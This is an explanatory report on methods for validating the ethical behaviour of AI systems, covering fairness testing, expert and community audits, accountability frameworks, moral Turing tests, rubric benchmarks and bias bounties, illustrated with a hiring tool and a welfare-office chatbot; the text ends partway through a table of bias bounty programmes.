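# Validating the ethical behaviour of AI systems through community review, fairness testing and expert audit

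## What is checked, who checks it and what accountability means

Validating the ethical behaviour of an AI system means checking whether it meets an ethical standard that someone has set, in the conditions where people use it. For a program that ranks job applicants, the standard might be that men and women with equal qualifications get equal scores. Three methods of checking are common. In community review, people without specialist training, especially users and those the system affects, look for problems. Fairness testing uses numerical measures to compare how a system treats different groups of people. In an expert audit, specialists compare evidence about the system with a stated standard.

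Demand for these checks grew out of harm that AI systems had already caused. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a study of the people and organisations that audit AI systems, cites automated systems that wrongly denied welfare benefits, kidney transplants and mortgages to people of colour, and wrongful arrests in which biased face recognition played a part. It also describes a field with few agreed standards, where auditors still debate what an audit should contain. If a company says only that its system has passed an audit, readers therefore do not know what the auditors examined, who they were, or whether anybody had to act on the findings.

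### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which establishes whether developers built a system to its specification, from validation, which establishes whether the system's behaviour is acceptable in actual use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *Outline* (2025) of a proposed standard on AI testing gives the example of a software company that verifies its product against a client's specification and a buyer that validates the product against the needs of its own business. The buyer has to know more, because validation depends on the use, the context and the requirements of the organisation that will run the system.

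Suppose an employer orders a tool that scores each CV by its similarity to the CVs of the firm's best current staff. Engineers can verify that the tool computes similarity correctly and gives the same CV the same score every time. The tool could pass both checks and still mark down anyone who took years off to raise children, because few of the current staff did so. The fault would be in the specification, which the engineers followed, and the employer would find it only by looking at how the tool scores real applicants. For the same reason, a vendor that advertises a hiring tool as "validated" without naming a use has made an incomplete claim. NIST's risk management framework for AI ties validation to "a specific intended use or application".

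In August 2026 NIST was still inviting comments on how to define both words for AI, in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" in a different sense, to mean confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used to train a model. Anyone reading an audit report should check which sense it uses.

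Ethical behaviour is harder to validate than, say, a payroll program, partly because people disagree about the standard. Machine ethics is the field that tries to build moral reasoning into machines. In *Evaluating Machine Ethics*, Louise Dennis, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester, observes that the field has no widely accepted benchmarks and no standard list of properties that an ethical system should have. She gives the example of a robot that follows Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which rank human safety above obedience and obedience above the robot's own survival. Researchers can prove mathematically that such a robot accepts a plan that is worse for its own survival only when that plan does better on obedience or human safety. The proof establishes that the program applies the ranking, but not that the ranking is good ethics, and Dennis notes that Asimov's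 laws have many critics.

Developers also cannot safely assume that everyone shares their values. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) cites research by Jakesch and colleagues showing that people who work on AI can have different priorities from the general population. A developer could set a standard in good faith, meet it, and still miss what applicants care about most. Some proposals, such as the moral Turing test, try to avoid choosing a standard. In that test, a judge compares a machine's answers to moral questions with a person's.

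Harm also depends on context. A tool that misreads one CV in fifty is a nuisance if a recruiter reads every CV anyway, but if the employer rejects people automatically, some of them will miss out on a job because of its errors. NIST adds that the developer of a model understands the model but seldom learns how resellers and customers will use it, while the final user knows the setting but lacks the technical insight. NIST also warns that a system that performs well in one evaluation may behave differently once people interact with it in other ways, that results hold only for a time, and that some aims are hard to turn into tests. "Treat applicants with respect" is probably one of these aims, at least in part.

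### Three questions about one hiring tool

A retailer might use an AI tool to screen applicants for shop jobs. Applicants would record answers on video, the tool would score the answers, and a recruiter would see only the applicants who scored above a cut-off.

In a community review, applicants can report the harms they notice. They might say that the tool cuts off people who stammer, or that it offers no way to ask for help when the camera fails. The developers may never have thought to test for either problem.

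Fairness testing is a narrower check of whether selection rates differ by group. If the tool passes 120 of 400 men and 84 of 400 women, the rates are 30 per cent and 21 per cent. The nine-percentage-point gap could come from the scoring, the cut-off or differences between the two sets of applicants, and the rates alone are not enough to separate these causes.

An expert audit can address a third question, whether the company followed sound practice. Auditors might ask who tested the tool before launch, on which applicants, and what the company did with the results, then compare the answers with a written standard. For example, the consultancy ORCAA audited HireVue, a company that sells candidate screening. According to *Who Audits the Auditors?*, ORCAA assessed HireVue's documentation and interviewed people inside and outside the company.

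The answers can differ. The retailer's tool could pass men and women at equal rates and still humiliate applicants who stammer, and a company with careful procedures could still end up with unequal pass rates for men and women.

### Model, product and organisation

In such a case, "the AI system" covers several things that a checker could examine. It may be based on a general-purpose model, trained by an AI company that doesn't know about the retailer. A vendor builds a product on that model by adding instructions, a scoring scale and an interface. The retailer runs the product, picks the cut-off, and decides whether a person reviews any rejected applications and how to handle complaints.

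A finding about one of these does not automatically apply to the others. The model might rate two equally good answers alike when a researcher tests it alone, but the vendor might instruct it to reward "energy", which could put older applicants at a disadvantage. The product might score applicants fairly, but the retailer might set a higher cut-off in some branches than in others. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion that comes from judging the whole by one part or by a simplified picture. They write about safety and security at the companies that build the most advanced AI, where they trace risk to the interaction of software, computing hardware and governance, but their reasoning applies equally well to a hiring tool. Likewise, an auditor who reads only the retailer's policies learns how the retailer means to treat applicants, but would still have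 to look at the product's output to learn how the retailer actually treats them.

Checking the organisation that uses an AI system does not remove the need to check what the system is built on. Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's advanced model is fully credible only if the underlying model or system has also been audited. This is a demanding condition, and a retailer has little power to get that audit done.

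### First-, second- and third-party audits

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (International Organization for Standardization, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process. The auditor gathers objective evidence and evaluates it to determine how far the organisation being audited meets a set of requirements, called the audit criteria. An expert can still study a system and offer an opinion without such criteria, but the study is not an audit by this definition.

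Audits also differ in who carries them out. In a first-party audit, the developer examines itself; in a second-party audit, a contractor or customer of the developer examines it; and in a third-party audit, an independent outside body does. AI researchers and ISO define these categories differently. *Who Audits the Auditors?* treats internal teams as first parties, contractors as second parties, and only people with no contractual tie to the auditee as third parties. ISO also counts audits that others do on the organisation's behalf as first-party audits. Its third parties are public authorities and independent auditing organisations, such as those that issue certificates.

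| Who carries out the audit | Label in AI research | Label under ISO's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | First-party | First-party |
| A consultancy that the developer hires to examine its system | Second-party | First-party, since it acts on the developer's behalf |
| An employer that examines a tool it buys | No clear label | Second-party |
| A certification body that the developer pays | Second-party, since a contract ties the two | Third-party |
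| A regulator acting under its own powers | Third-party | Third-party |

The difference has already caused a public dispute. Pymetrics, another seller of candidate screening, paid outside researchers to audit its product. They examined its code and tested it on deliberately biased data, then published the method and results in a peer-reviewed paper with several pymetrics employees as co-authors. According to *Who Audits the Auditors?*, many members of the academic community where the paper appeared signed an open letter objecting to the company marketing the work as a "third-party audit". The label also matters legally in places such as New York City, where a law requires outside audits of automated hiring tools.

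An auditor's position affects what they can see and what the public learns. Internal teams usually have the fullest access but rarely publish, which is one reason outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025). The outcome of one internal review did become known in 2018, when news broke that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm after the review found discrimination against women. Sasha Costanza-Chock, a co-author of *Who Audits the Auditors?*, said in Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?* that second-party auditors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements, and that third-party auditors share their findings but have the least access to the system.

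*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on auditing how AI systems fit together, found that over half of the documents specify no auditor role. Most of the auditors it identified were neither external nor independent. More than 66 per cent of the audits were concepts or proposals, so the figures reflect a young research field more than the work of practising auditors.

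### Accountability

A competent check can still change nothing, because whether it helps anyone hold a company to account depends on what happens around it. The everyday use of "accountability" is too loose to be much help here. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) was about the institutions of the European Union, and researchers have since applied his definition to AI.

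Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor answers. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the retailer's case, the actor could be the retailer or the vendor, and the forum could be a court or an employment regulator. Kun gives other pairings: a manager who reviews AI developers, voters who judge politicians on their AI policies, and stakeholder groups that start an audit and publicise the results.

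Scholars dispute whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think it is enough for the actor to report to the forum, justify itself and debate with it. Bovens disagrees, because the possibility of sanctions, even if the forum never uses them, separates being held to account from handing over information without commitment. Kun agrees with Bovens: "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." Bovens defines consequences broadly, including reputational damage from bad publicity as well as fines and court orders, and they may come from someone other than the forum. An ombudsman or a public audit office can expose mismanagement without having the power to correct it, and relies on parliament to press the minister. AI auditors, too, often have to rely on others to correct the problems they expose.

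This narrow definition excludes transparency and consultation, which companies readily present as accountability. A vendor that posts test results on its website gives a potential forum information it could use, but no particular body has to scrutinise the results and the vendor does not have to answer anyone's questions. If the retailer asks applicants' groups for their views before it buys a tool, it may well buy a better one, but consulting them does not explain its past conduct to anyone who can judge it.

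Bovens also describes what he calls the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, an outsider struggles to work out who should answer for it. Hiring tools are prone to this problem because the retailer can blame the vendor's scoring, the vendor can blame the model, and the model's developer can reply that it never intended the model for hiring. A forum can hold an organisation responsible as a whole without tracing each person's share, but it still has to decide which organisation.

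Four questions follow from the definition, and they apply to any check of an AI system:

- **Who can demand an answer?** This identifies the forum.
- **On what evidence?** The forum needs material with which to question the actor's explanation and reach a judgement.
- **From whom?** This identifies the actor, whether developer, vendor or user organisation.
- **With what consequence?** Something must be able to happen to the actor if the judgement goes against it.

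At Amazon, those in charge of the hiring project could use evidence from an internal review to demand an answer from the team that built it, and the company dropped the algorithm. An internal review like this gives job applicants no standing to demand anything. HireVue had an outside audit, but *Who Audits the Auditors?* notes that critics accused the company of misrepresenting the results and putting the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement, which limited the evidence others could use against it. Northpointe sold a score that courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica, which had no contract with the company, published an analysis showing that the score wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. The publicity was a consequence for Northpointe in Bovens's broad sense, but ProPublica had no power to make the company answer.

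## Turning an ethical expectation into a claim that can be tested

The expectation that a system "should be ethical" can't be tested because it doesn't define what would count as failure. A testable claim has five parts: the behaviour in question, the population it concerns, the conditions of use, the standard that separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, and the threshold at which the system fails.

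### A benefits chatbot, worked through

Suppose a city's welfare office puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about housing benefit. The office wants it not to discourage eligible people from applying. This is more definite than "ethical", but two careful testers could still reach opposite results. One might count only false statements that a person does not qualify. The other might also count an answer that opens with a warning about fraud penalties and scares off a nervous applicant. The office could settle the matter like this:

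| Part | First attempt | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Discourages people | Says or implies that the person does not qualify, advises against applying, or leaves out how to apply when asked |
| Population | Eligible people | Adults whose circumstances, as they describe them, meet the written eligibility rules, including people writing in a second language |
| Conditions of use | On the website | The version live in March, with its usual instructions and documents, in conversations of up to ten messages |
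| Standard | It shouldn't do this | The eligibility rules, plus written guidance on fair advice that two benefits advisers apply to each transcript |
| Threshold | Too often | More than 1 per cent of conversations, overall or in any listed group |

The behaviour tested has to be something the chatbot does, not an opinion it states. *Benchmarking Machine Ethics* (Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan, 2026) separates moral judgement from moral choice. In its example, a user asks a chatbot to make pornographic images of an ex-partner. The chatbot makes a judgement when it retrieves the information that this is wrong, and a choice when it refuses. The benefits chatbot could likewise answer a question about the ethics of welfare advice well and then discourage the next applicant, so the testers need conversations in which people ask for help. Whether those people go on to apply is a separate claim, which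 the office could test only by following up with them.

An overall failure rate can hide a high failure rate in one group. Suppose the testers run 2,000 conversations, and the chatbot discourages 9 of 1,800 fluent writers (0.5 per cent) and 10 of 200 people writing in a second language (5 per cent). The overall rate is 0.95 per cent, so the chatbot would pass if the threshold applied only to the overall rate and not to each group.

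The threshold also determines how much testing the office needs. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, 299 randomly drawn conversations would contain at least one failure about 95 per cent of the time, since 0.99 to the power of 299 is roughly 0.05. Thirty conversations without a failure would therefore be weak evidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. The office also needs a second claim about people who do not qualify, because a chatbot that told everybody to apply would pass the first. The two thresholds can differ because an eligible person who gives up may lose months of rent support, which is a more serious loss than the evening an ineligible person may spend applying.

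Conditions of use are easy to leave vague. Developers also update a chatbot's model, safety rules and hidden instructions, sometimes without changing its name. Dennis and colleagues recommend that testers record the version, date and full configuration, and repeat the test over time. A chatbot can also give different answers to the same question, so one try per question isn't enough.

### Where the standard comes from

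The eligibility rules determine who qualifies, but not how encouraging an answer should be. The office needs another standard for that, and the standard it chooses affects who can challenge the result.

Law is the firmest source because it binds the office whether or not the office agrees, and because an applicant can dispute its meaning before a court or tribunal. But much unkind behaviour is lawful, and legal rules do not always come with a moral reason that a system could give. Dennis and colleagues mention a military system built on the rules of war, which forbid attacks on cultural heritage sites, though that ban may not be based on a more general value.

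A professional code describes what a competent person in a role owes a client. A code for benefits advisers might require them to explain every option, a requirement that translates fairly directly into test criteria. Members of the profession can argue over the code and clients can base complaints on it, but it usually binds only members, which excludes software vendors.

A developer's published principles state how its system will behave, so outsiders can hold the company to them, though the company can also rewrite them. Instructing a model to behave in a certain way doesn't guarantee that it will. DailyDilemmas, described by Dennis and colleagues, compared models' choices in 1,360 everyday moral conflicts with principles published by OpenAI and Anthropic. Instructions had only limited success in changing which values the models prioritised. The welfare office therefore can't use the line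 "always encourage eligible applicants" in its chatbot's instructions as proof that the chatbot does so.

Affected people know things that the other sources leave out, such as which phrases sound like a refusal to someone the office has refused before. They can contest a standard from experience, but they will not all agree, and the result depends on whom the office asks and how it samples them. A system can also take on unstated values from the people whose judgements it learned from. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* cites research by Fraser and colleagues on Delphi, a model trained on five sets of moral judgements. Fraser and colleagues suggest that Delphi's principles match liberal Western views, for instance in placing autonomy above community.

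A moral theory provides reasons, and it can be applied consistently to cases that no rule-writer foresaw. Anyone can argue against it, but no body has the authority to settle the argument. Theories also have gaps. Dennis and colleagues note that Kant's categorical imperative, which concerns whether someone is using a person as a means to an end, gives little help in weighing a person's health against their privacy.

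Most tests will probably mix these sources. The office should record the source of each criterion, so that an applicant who objects knows whether to go to a tribunal, a professional body or the vendor.

### The moral Turing test

Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed the moral Turing test in 2000. They adapted Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, in which a judge questions a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. In the moral version, the questions are about morality, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which answers are the machine's. Nobody has to decide whether the answers are right. The judge might identify the machine because its answers are better than the person's, so Allen and his colleagues also proposed a comparative version, in which the judge decides which set of answers is more moral and the machine passes if its set is at least as good. Unlike the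 first version, this one depends on the judge's own moral standards.

Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that both versions of the test examine talk about actions or descriptions of them, not the actions themselves. Someone can explain very well why helping others is right and never help anyone. Thomas and Hussain draw on a 2016 critique by Arnold and Scheutz, who also objected to imitation as a goal because it rewards a machine for deceiving the judge and accepts reasoning as poor as the human's, even if the machine could do better. Arnold and Scheutz wanted developers to build systems whose reasoning people can inspect and whose conduct reliably follows from it.

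Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran what they believed was the first systematic trial. They asked 68 undergraduates and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. The acts ranged from an armed robbery to wearing a T-shirt at a funeral. For each act, the researchers paired the best student answer with GPT-4's first answer, and 286 US adults compared the pairs without knowing that a machine had written half of the answers. The participants rated GPT-4's answers as more virtuous, trustworthy, intelligent, fair and rational, with no significant difference in compassion. The researchers then revealed that one answer in each pair came from a chatbot, and 80 per cent of participants correctly identified it more than half the time.

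GPT-4 passed the comparative test but failed the original one. Its answers averaged 405 characters, against 324 for the human answers, and 70 per cent of participants named length as a difference. The human answers also came from an introductory philosophy course, which is a modest standard for comparison.

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, put 60 scenarios to 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model family, and had 230 other people assess the answers. These raters correctly identified the source 64 per cent of the time for the weaker model and 71 per cent for the stronger. When the researchers shortened the weaker model's answers and added typing errors, accuracy fell below 60 per cent but remained better than chance. In the most emotionally charged dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save five others, raters agreed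 more with the machines' answers than with the humans'. Yet overall they agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, regardless of who wrote them, so ratings in such a test partly reflect guesses about authorship.

*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), the journal version, reverses one of the preprint's findings. The preprint described the models as much more utilitarian than people in those charged dilemmas, meaning readier to sacrifice one person for several. The journal version reports that they were no more utilitarian, and that the stronger model was less so. The two versions also disagree about whether the human participants accepted a sacrifice more readily when they would cause it indirectly. The preprint reported no significant difference, while the journal version reports one from the same test statistic. The preprint counted a result as significant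 only if chance alone would produce one that strong less than once in a thousand times. A welfare office that picked its threshold after seeing the results could turn a failure into a pass in the same way.

Later studies suggest that the judge's preference is even less useful as a standard. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, found that people can see a model as comparable in expertise to a professional. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes such preferences to style. The advice itself may also be unstable. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes a study in which models favoured inaction and tended to answer "no" more often than "yes", even when the situations were logically identical. The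 welfare office should therefore test both "Should I apply?" and "Would I be wasting my time if I applied?"

### Scoring answers against an expert-written rubric

A rubric lists what a good answer should contain or avoid, and a grader checks each item separately. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 53 people with a background in moral philosophy write 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, and a second expert reviewed each rubric. The criteria cover whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations, weighs them against each other, reasons clearly, gives useful guidance and avoids harmful advice. Each criterion has a weight, from +3 for critically important content to −3 for critically damaging content.

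For one conversation with the benefits chatbot, a rubric might give +3 for stating that the person appears to qualify, +2 for explaining how to apply, +1 for mentioning free help with the form, and −3 for implying that an application would fail. A simple score is the share of the total weight, here 9, that an answer gets right, with avoiding the fault counting for 3. An answer that omits only the free help gets 8 out of 9, or 89 per cent. An answer that meets all the positive criteria but implies that the application would fail still gets 6 out of 9, or 67 per cent. Because the office set out to prevent that implication, it should report that criterion separately as well as including it in the total.

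Rubrics can score the quality of reasoning separately from the verdict. Chiu and colleagues checked this on 30 dilemmas. One group of experts wrote weak, middling and strong arguments for a conclusion, and a second group wrote strong arguments for the opposite conclusion. The rubrics distinguished the levels of quality, but the average scores for strong arguments on the two sides, 0.53 and 0.55, did not differ significantly. This approach suits dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree, but it suits the chatbot less well. Whether someone meets the eligibility rules usually has a right answer, and a wrong answer costs the applicant money even if it is well argued.

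Across 14 models in 2025, the reasoning written before the final answer met 81 per cent of the criteria on avoiding harm, but only 48 per cent of those on weighing considerations against each other. Scores also varied with the moral theory used as the standard. On a separate set of rubrics, each written for one theory, models averaged 66 per cent for Kantian ethics and 57 per cent for Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements between self-interested people. A developer could therefore get a higher score by choosing which theory to test against.

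Scores depend heavily on how the experts word the criteria. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, note that the instructions for *MoReBench* required experts to write criteria that most good answers would meet, without tying them to one line of argument. By their count, 44 per cent of the criteria in the public half of the set broke this rule. They had one language model rewrite those criteria and another review the changes. When they rescored the same answers, the average for 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

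Zhu and Lazar conclude that models reason about morality much better than the original scores suggested. They may be right, but the new criteria are more general and therefore easier to meet, and language models did the rewriting. The new rubrics barely separate Gemma 3 4B, a small model that scored 89.0, from the far larger Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 90.2. Zhu and Lazar also acknowledge that, without people doing the same task, nobody can tell whether a score is better or worse than a human's. It is safer to conclude that wording alone can move a score by 18 points, and that anyone who publishes a rubric score should publish the rubric with it.

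Graders also introduce errors. Before using a language model as the grader, Chiu and colleagues compared several candidate models' decisions with those of human experts on 100 scenarios. They chose one that scored about 76 out of 100 for accuracy in its weakest category. The best candidate scored about 77 but cost about 80 times as much. An office that automates its grading should do a similar comparison on its own transcripts.

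### Why existing benchmarks do not settle the claim

A benchmark is a fixed set of cases with a scoring method, which lets people compare systems. The survey by Dennis and colleagues gives the welfare office little support for skipping its own test when it buys a model with a high score on an ethics benchmark. The survey covers representative examples and does not claim to be complete.

Dennis and colleagues write that earlier work in machine ethics relied on small prototypes and toy examples, citing a 2021 survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues. Researchers mostly tested how well a program implemented a particular theory, using mathematical proof or versions of the Turing test. Some later built shared test environments, including a set of fifteen text adventure games with moral labels and a simulation of energy sharing. As far as Dennis and colleagues know, nobody outside the teams that made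 these environments uses them.

Benchmarks for language models are more plentiful, but they measure different things, so a model could do well on one and badly on another. MoralBench compares a model's agreement with moral statements against survey answers from the public. The Greatest Good Benchmark covers only utilitarian preferences. Morables tests whether models can pick the moral of a fable, but many of its 709 fables were probably in the models' training data, according to the paper.

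Many of these benchmarks also concentrate on dilemmas. In one standard case, Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin, could break into Carla's house to take hers. Dennis and colleagues observe that people considering using a machine mostly want to know whether it has basic moral competence, such as whether a household robot would interrupt a chore to stop a child falling downstairs. Who acts on the output also matters. In Hal's case, the machine only advises and Hal decides. The benefits chatbot also only advises, but an applicant who trusts it may never ask anybody else.

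Dennis and colleagues call for researchers to maintain a shared set of cases that allows a range of acceptable answers. Until one exists for welfare advice, the office has to write its own cases, and its staff may not know how a frightened or confused applicant phrases a question.

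## Asking users and affected people to look for problems

The welfare office can ask benefit applicants to help it find test cases. In a community review, applicants would use the chatbot without a list of faults to check and report anything that seems harmful. The office could then turn a reported problem into a testable claim and measure how often the problem happens.

Users also investigate systems without being asked. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) collects 15 cases in which people noticed and investigated harmful behaviour in systems they were already using, such as a search engine, a credit card or a translation service. Later papers call this kind of investigation a user-driven audit. Some of these people were computer scientists, but many had no special knowledge of algorithms.

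### How Twitter users tested its image cropping

In 2020 Twitter cropped photos for previews with an algorithm that predicted which part of a picture people would look at and centred the preview there. That September Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted a screenshot of a video call to show that Zoom's software had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. Twitter's preview showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. When he swapped the two sides of the picture and posted it again, the preview still showed only him.

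Other users began running their own tests. One put Mitch McConnell, a white US senator, and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and McConnell appeared in the preview whichever end he was on. When somebody suggested that McConnell's red tie might explain the result, a user swapped it with Obama's blue one, and McConnell still appeared. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, or tried cartoon characters and dogs. Nobody coordinated these tests, but the tie swap was a proper controlled comparison because it changed one feature and kept the rest the same.

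A few striking pictures could not show how often the algorithm favoured white faces. Twitter then ran further tests and found that the algorithm was more likely to favour white people than Black people, according to Tech Monitor's *Could bias bounty competitions tackle AI discrimination*. In 2021 the company gave users control over how their pictures appeared.

Twitter had said it tested the algorithm for bias before using it. Shen and colleagues attribute the failure to people using the service in ways the team had not anticipated. They also describe a team at another company that spent months reducing gender and racial bias in software that writes image captions. That team learned only after launch that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". In both cases, the developers' tests for bias covered only the situations they had thought of.

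Users do not pursue every fault with the same energy. In January 2019 someone noticed that Twitter's algorithm had cropped the women's heads out of a picture of two women and two men but kept the men's. Few people joined in, and it had little effect. The people who started the two cropping audits had similarly large followings, and Shen and colleagues leave open why only one spread.

Publicity is also a poor guide to whether a complaint is correct. Hotel guests on Booking.com discovered that giving the lowest mark on every question produced a score of 2.5 out of 10, but the site gave them no way to talk to each other, and the case attracted little attention. Business owners accused the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising. They had a forum where they could discuss their complaints, and the case led to lawsuits and wide publicity, although they never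 proved the accusation.

### What people find when researchers ask them

*Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-part study of how users look for harm, with 23 participants. In hour-long interviews, participants searched Google Images for things such as a librarian or a wedding and said aloud what they noticed. They then kept a diary of possible harms online for 14 days. Finally, some joined workshops of three to five people to investigate a few of the diary reports.

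Participants usually spotted the biases that the researchers had expected, and found others as well. The researchers had chosen the wedding search partly because the results lacked same-sex couples, and many participants pointed out that disabled people were missing too. In the diaries, 22 people submitted 160 reports. They had come across 74 of the problems in everyday use and found the other 86 by looking for them, so a review that relies on only one of these methods would probably miss many problems.

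The reports varied in quality. Only 77 of the 160 described a problem as both harmful and related to an algorithm. Participants also disagreed about the same kind of evidence. After searching for "beautiful woman", one thought the results represented every race, while another saw nobody with a different skin tone. Ten participants said they found it hard to tell whether a bias was really there.

In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) tried to give users evidence about a whole system instead of a few examples. They built IndieLabel, a web tool for auditing Perspective API. Perspective scores how toxic a comment is, and publishers have used it to moderate their comment sections. A user first rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". IndieLabel uses those ratings to predict how the user would rate a much larger set. The user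 then picks a topic, looks at comments where Perspective's score differs from the prediction, and selects examples for a report. Auditing several topics takes about half an hour, according to Stanford's AI research institute, HAI.

Seventeen people without technical training tried the tool. They found problems that expert audits had already identified and others that had received less attention. Perspective gave low scores to some veiled forms of hate, and high scores to slurs that the groups they target have reclaimed. Participants sometimes disagreed. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when the writer used it as an insult, while others wanted it banned altogether.

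IndieLabel saves users from rating thousands of comments by predicting their opinions, but it may predict them wrongly. When the tool shows a disagreement between the user and Perspective, the user may not actually disagree. Users therefore need to read the examples before they report them.

### Running a search step by step

The welfare office could organise its own review in six steps. The first is to recruit people who differ in ways that matter to the service, such as first language, disability, type of work and experience of claiming. Advertising for volunteers isn't enough. DeVos and colleagues invited every man who completed their screening form and still had half as many men as women, and nobody who applied described themselves as very conservative.

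In *Investigating What Factors Influence Users' Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024) showed 2,179 people three sets of image search results that earlier research had identified as biased, plus a neutral one. People from marginalised gender or sexual orientation groups tended to rate the biased results as more harmful, as did people who often experienced discrimination and people with friends or relatives in marginalised groups. Belonging to a marginalised race had no similar effect, and neither did being good with technology. When deciding whom to invite, the office therefore shouldn't assume that one person can represent a group, or that it needs people with technical skills.

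Next, to prompt ideas, the office could ask participants what has gone wrong when they dealt with officials before, and have them try the same situation on the chatbot. Most participants in the study by DeVos and colleagues drew on their own experience, conversations or the news. A few examples help people start, but a long list would steer them towards faults the office already knows about.

Participants would then compare outputs. Google Images displays many results at once, which helped people notice patterns, but a chatbot gives one answer at a time. The office could show several answers side by side, such as the answers a cleaner and an accountant get to the same question. Participants should compare them alone at first, so that the first person to speak doesn't influence what everyone else looks for.

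In the fourth step, they would meet to discuss what they found. In the workshops that DeVos and colleagues ran, participants used their own experience to interpret other people's reports and asked what information was missing. One group looking into YouTube's recommendations wanted to know the user's age, gender and search history, and whether the user had turned on personalised advertising. Any of these might have explained what the user saw.

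Somebody then has to check each report by repeating the conversation on the same version of the chatbot. If the fault doesn't appear again, the office should keep the report and mark it as unconfirmed, since a chatbot can give different answers to the same messages.

The last step is to write a report that an engineer can use. DeVos and colleagues gave their groups a template for recording who should receive the report, what happened, what evidence they had or still needed, and what should happen next. "The chatbot is rude to foreigners" gives an engineer little to investigate. A more useful report might read: "On 4 March the chatbot told a part-time cleaner that people with jobs rarely qualify. Her income was below the limit. It gave similar answers in six of ten repeats, but in only one of ten after we corrected her grammar. We attach all 20 conversations." The office would still need a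 larger test to establish how often this happens.

### When nobody reports a fault

Suppose each reviewer, working independently, has a 1 per cent chance of noticing a particular fault. As with the 299 test conversations, the chance that all *n* reviewers miss it is 0.99 to the power of *n*. Some people who notice a fault will not report it, so the table also gives the result if only half of those who notice it report it.

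| Reviewers | Chance of a report if everyone who notices reports | Chance of a report if half do |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 14% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% |

With 100 reviewers, the office would have more than a one-in-three chance of hearing nothing about a fault that exists, even if everyone who noticed it reported it. If the chatbot had 20 such faults, the reviewers would miss about seven of them on average. If the office initially thought a certain fault had a 50 per cent chance of existing, hearing nothing about it from 100 reviewers should lower that estimate only to about 27 per cent.

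The choice of reviewers can matter more than their number. If only people writing in a second language can notice a fault, and each of them has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, a panel of 100 that includes two such people has a 19 per cent chance of finding it. A panel of 30 such people would have a 96 per cent chance. These figures assume that each reviewer notices faults independently, but reviewers who share a background or copy each other's ideas will tend to miss the same things. An office that reports "no problems found" should therefore say how many people looked, who they were and what they tried.

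### Bias bounties

Developers can get more people to look for problems by paying those who find them. Software companies have long offered "bug bounties" to outsiders who find security flaws, and a bias bounty applies the idea to unfair behaviour. Twitter ran the first known bias bounty in 2021, on the cropping algorithm that its users had already criticised.

*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) describes the rules of Twitter's bias bounty. Entrants received the model and its code, and had a week to submit a description of a harm and code that reproduced it. Submissions had to add something substantial to Twitter's published analysis. Four judges awarded points based on the type of harm, giving more for harms that arose from ordinary pictures than for those that required a doctored image. They adjusted the score for factors such as severity, the number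 of people affected and the quality of the evidence. First prize was $3,500, and four smaller prizes brought the total to $7,000.

The organisers said that entries covered a variety of biases beyond race and gender, and that some came from people without expertise in machine learning. Communications of the ACM reports roughly 100 different identifications of bias. Kucenko and colleagues cite a critic's estimate that about 25 participants went unrewarded, which suggests around 30 entrants. Both figures could be right if some entrants identified several biases.

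Critics questioned the choice of target and the scoring. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, called the cropping tool relatively unimportant and noted that the algorithms behind Twitter's timeline and advertising stayed closed. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harm from AI, pointed out that giving more points for harms that affect more people discourages entrants from investigating harms to small groups, such as trans people. It also objected that Twitter did not publish the winning scores or reward the users who had first raised the problem.

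Kucenko and colleagues searched for other programmes up to November 2024 and found five in total.

| Organiser and year | What entrants worked on | Prize pool |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | Harms from its image-cropping algorithm | $7,000 |
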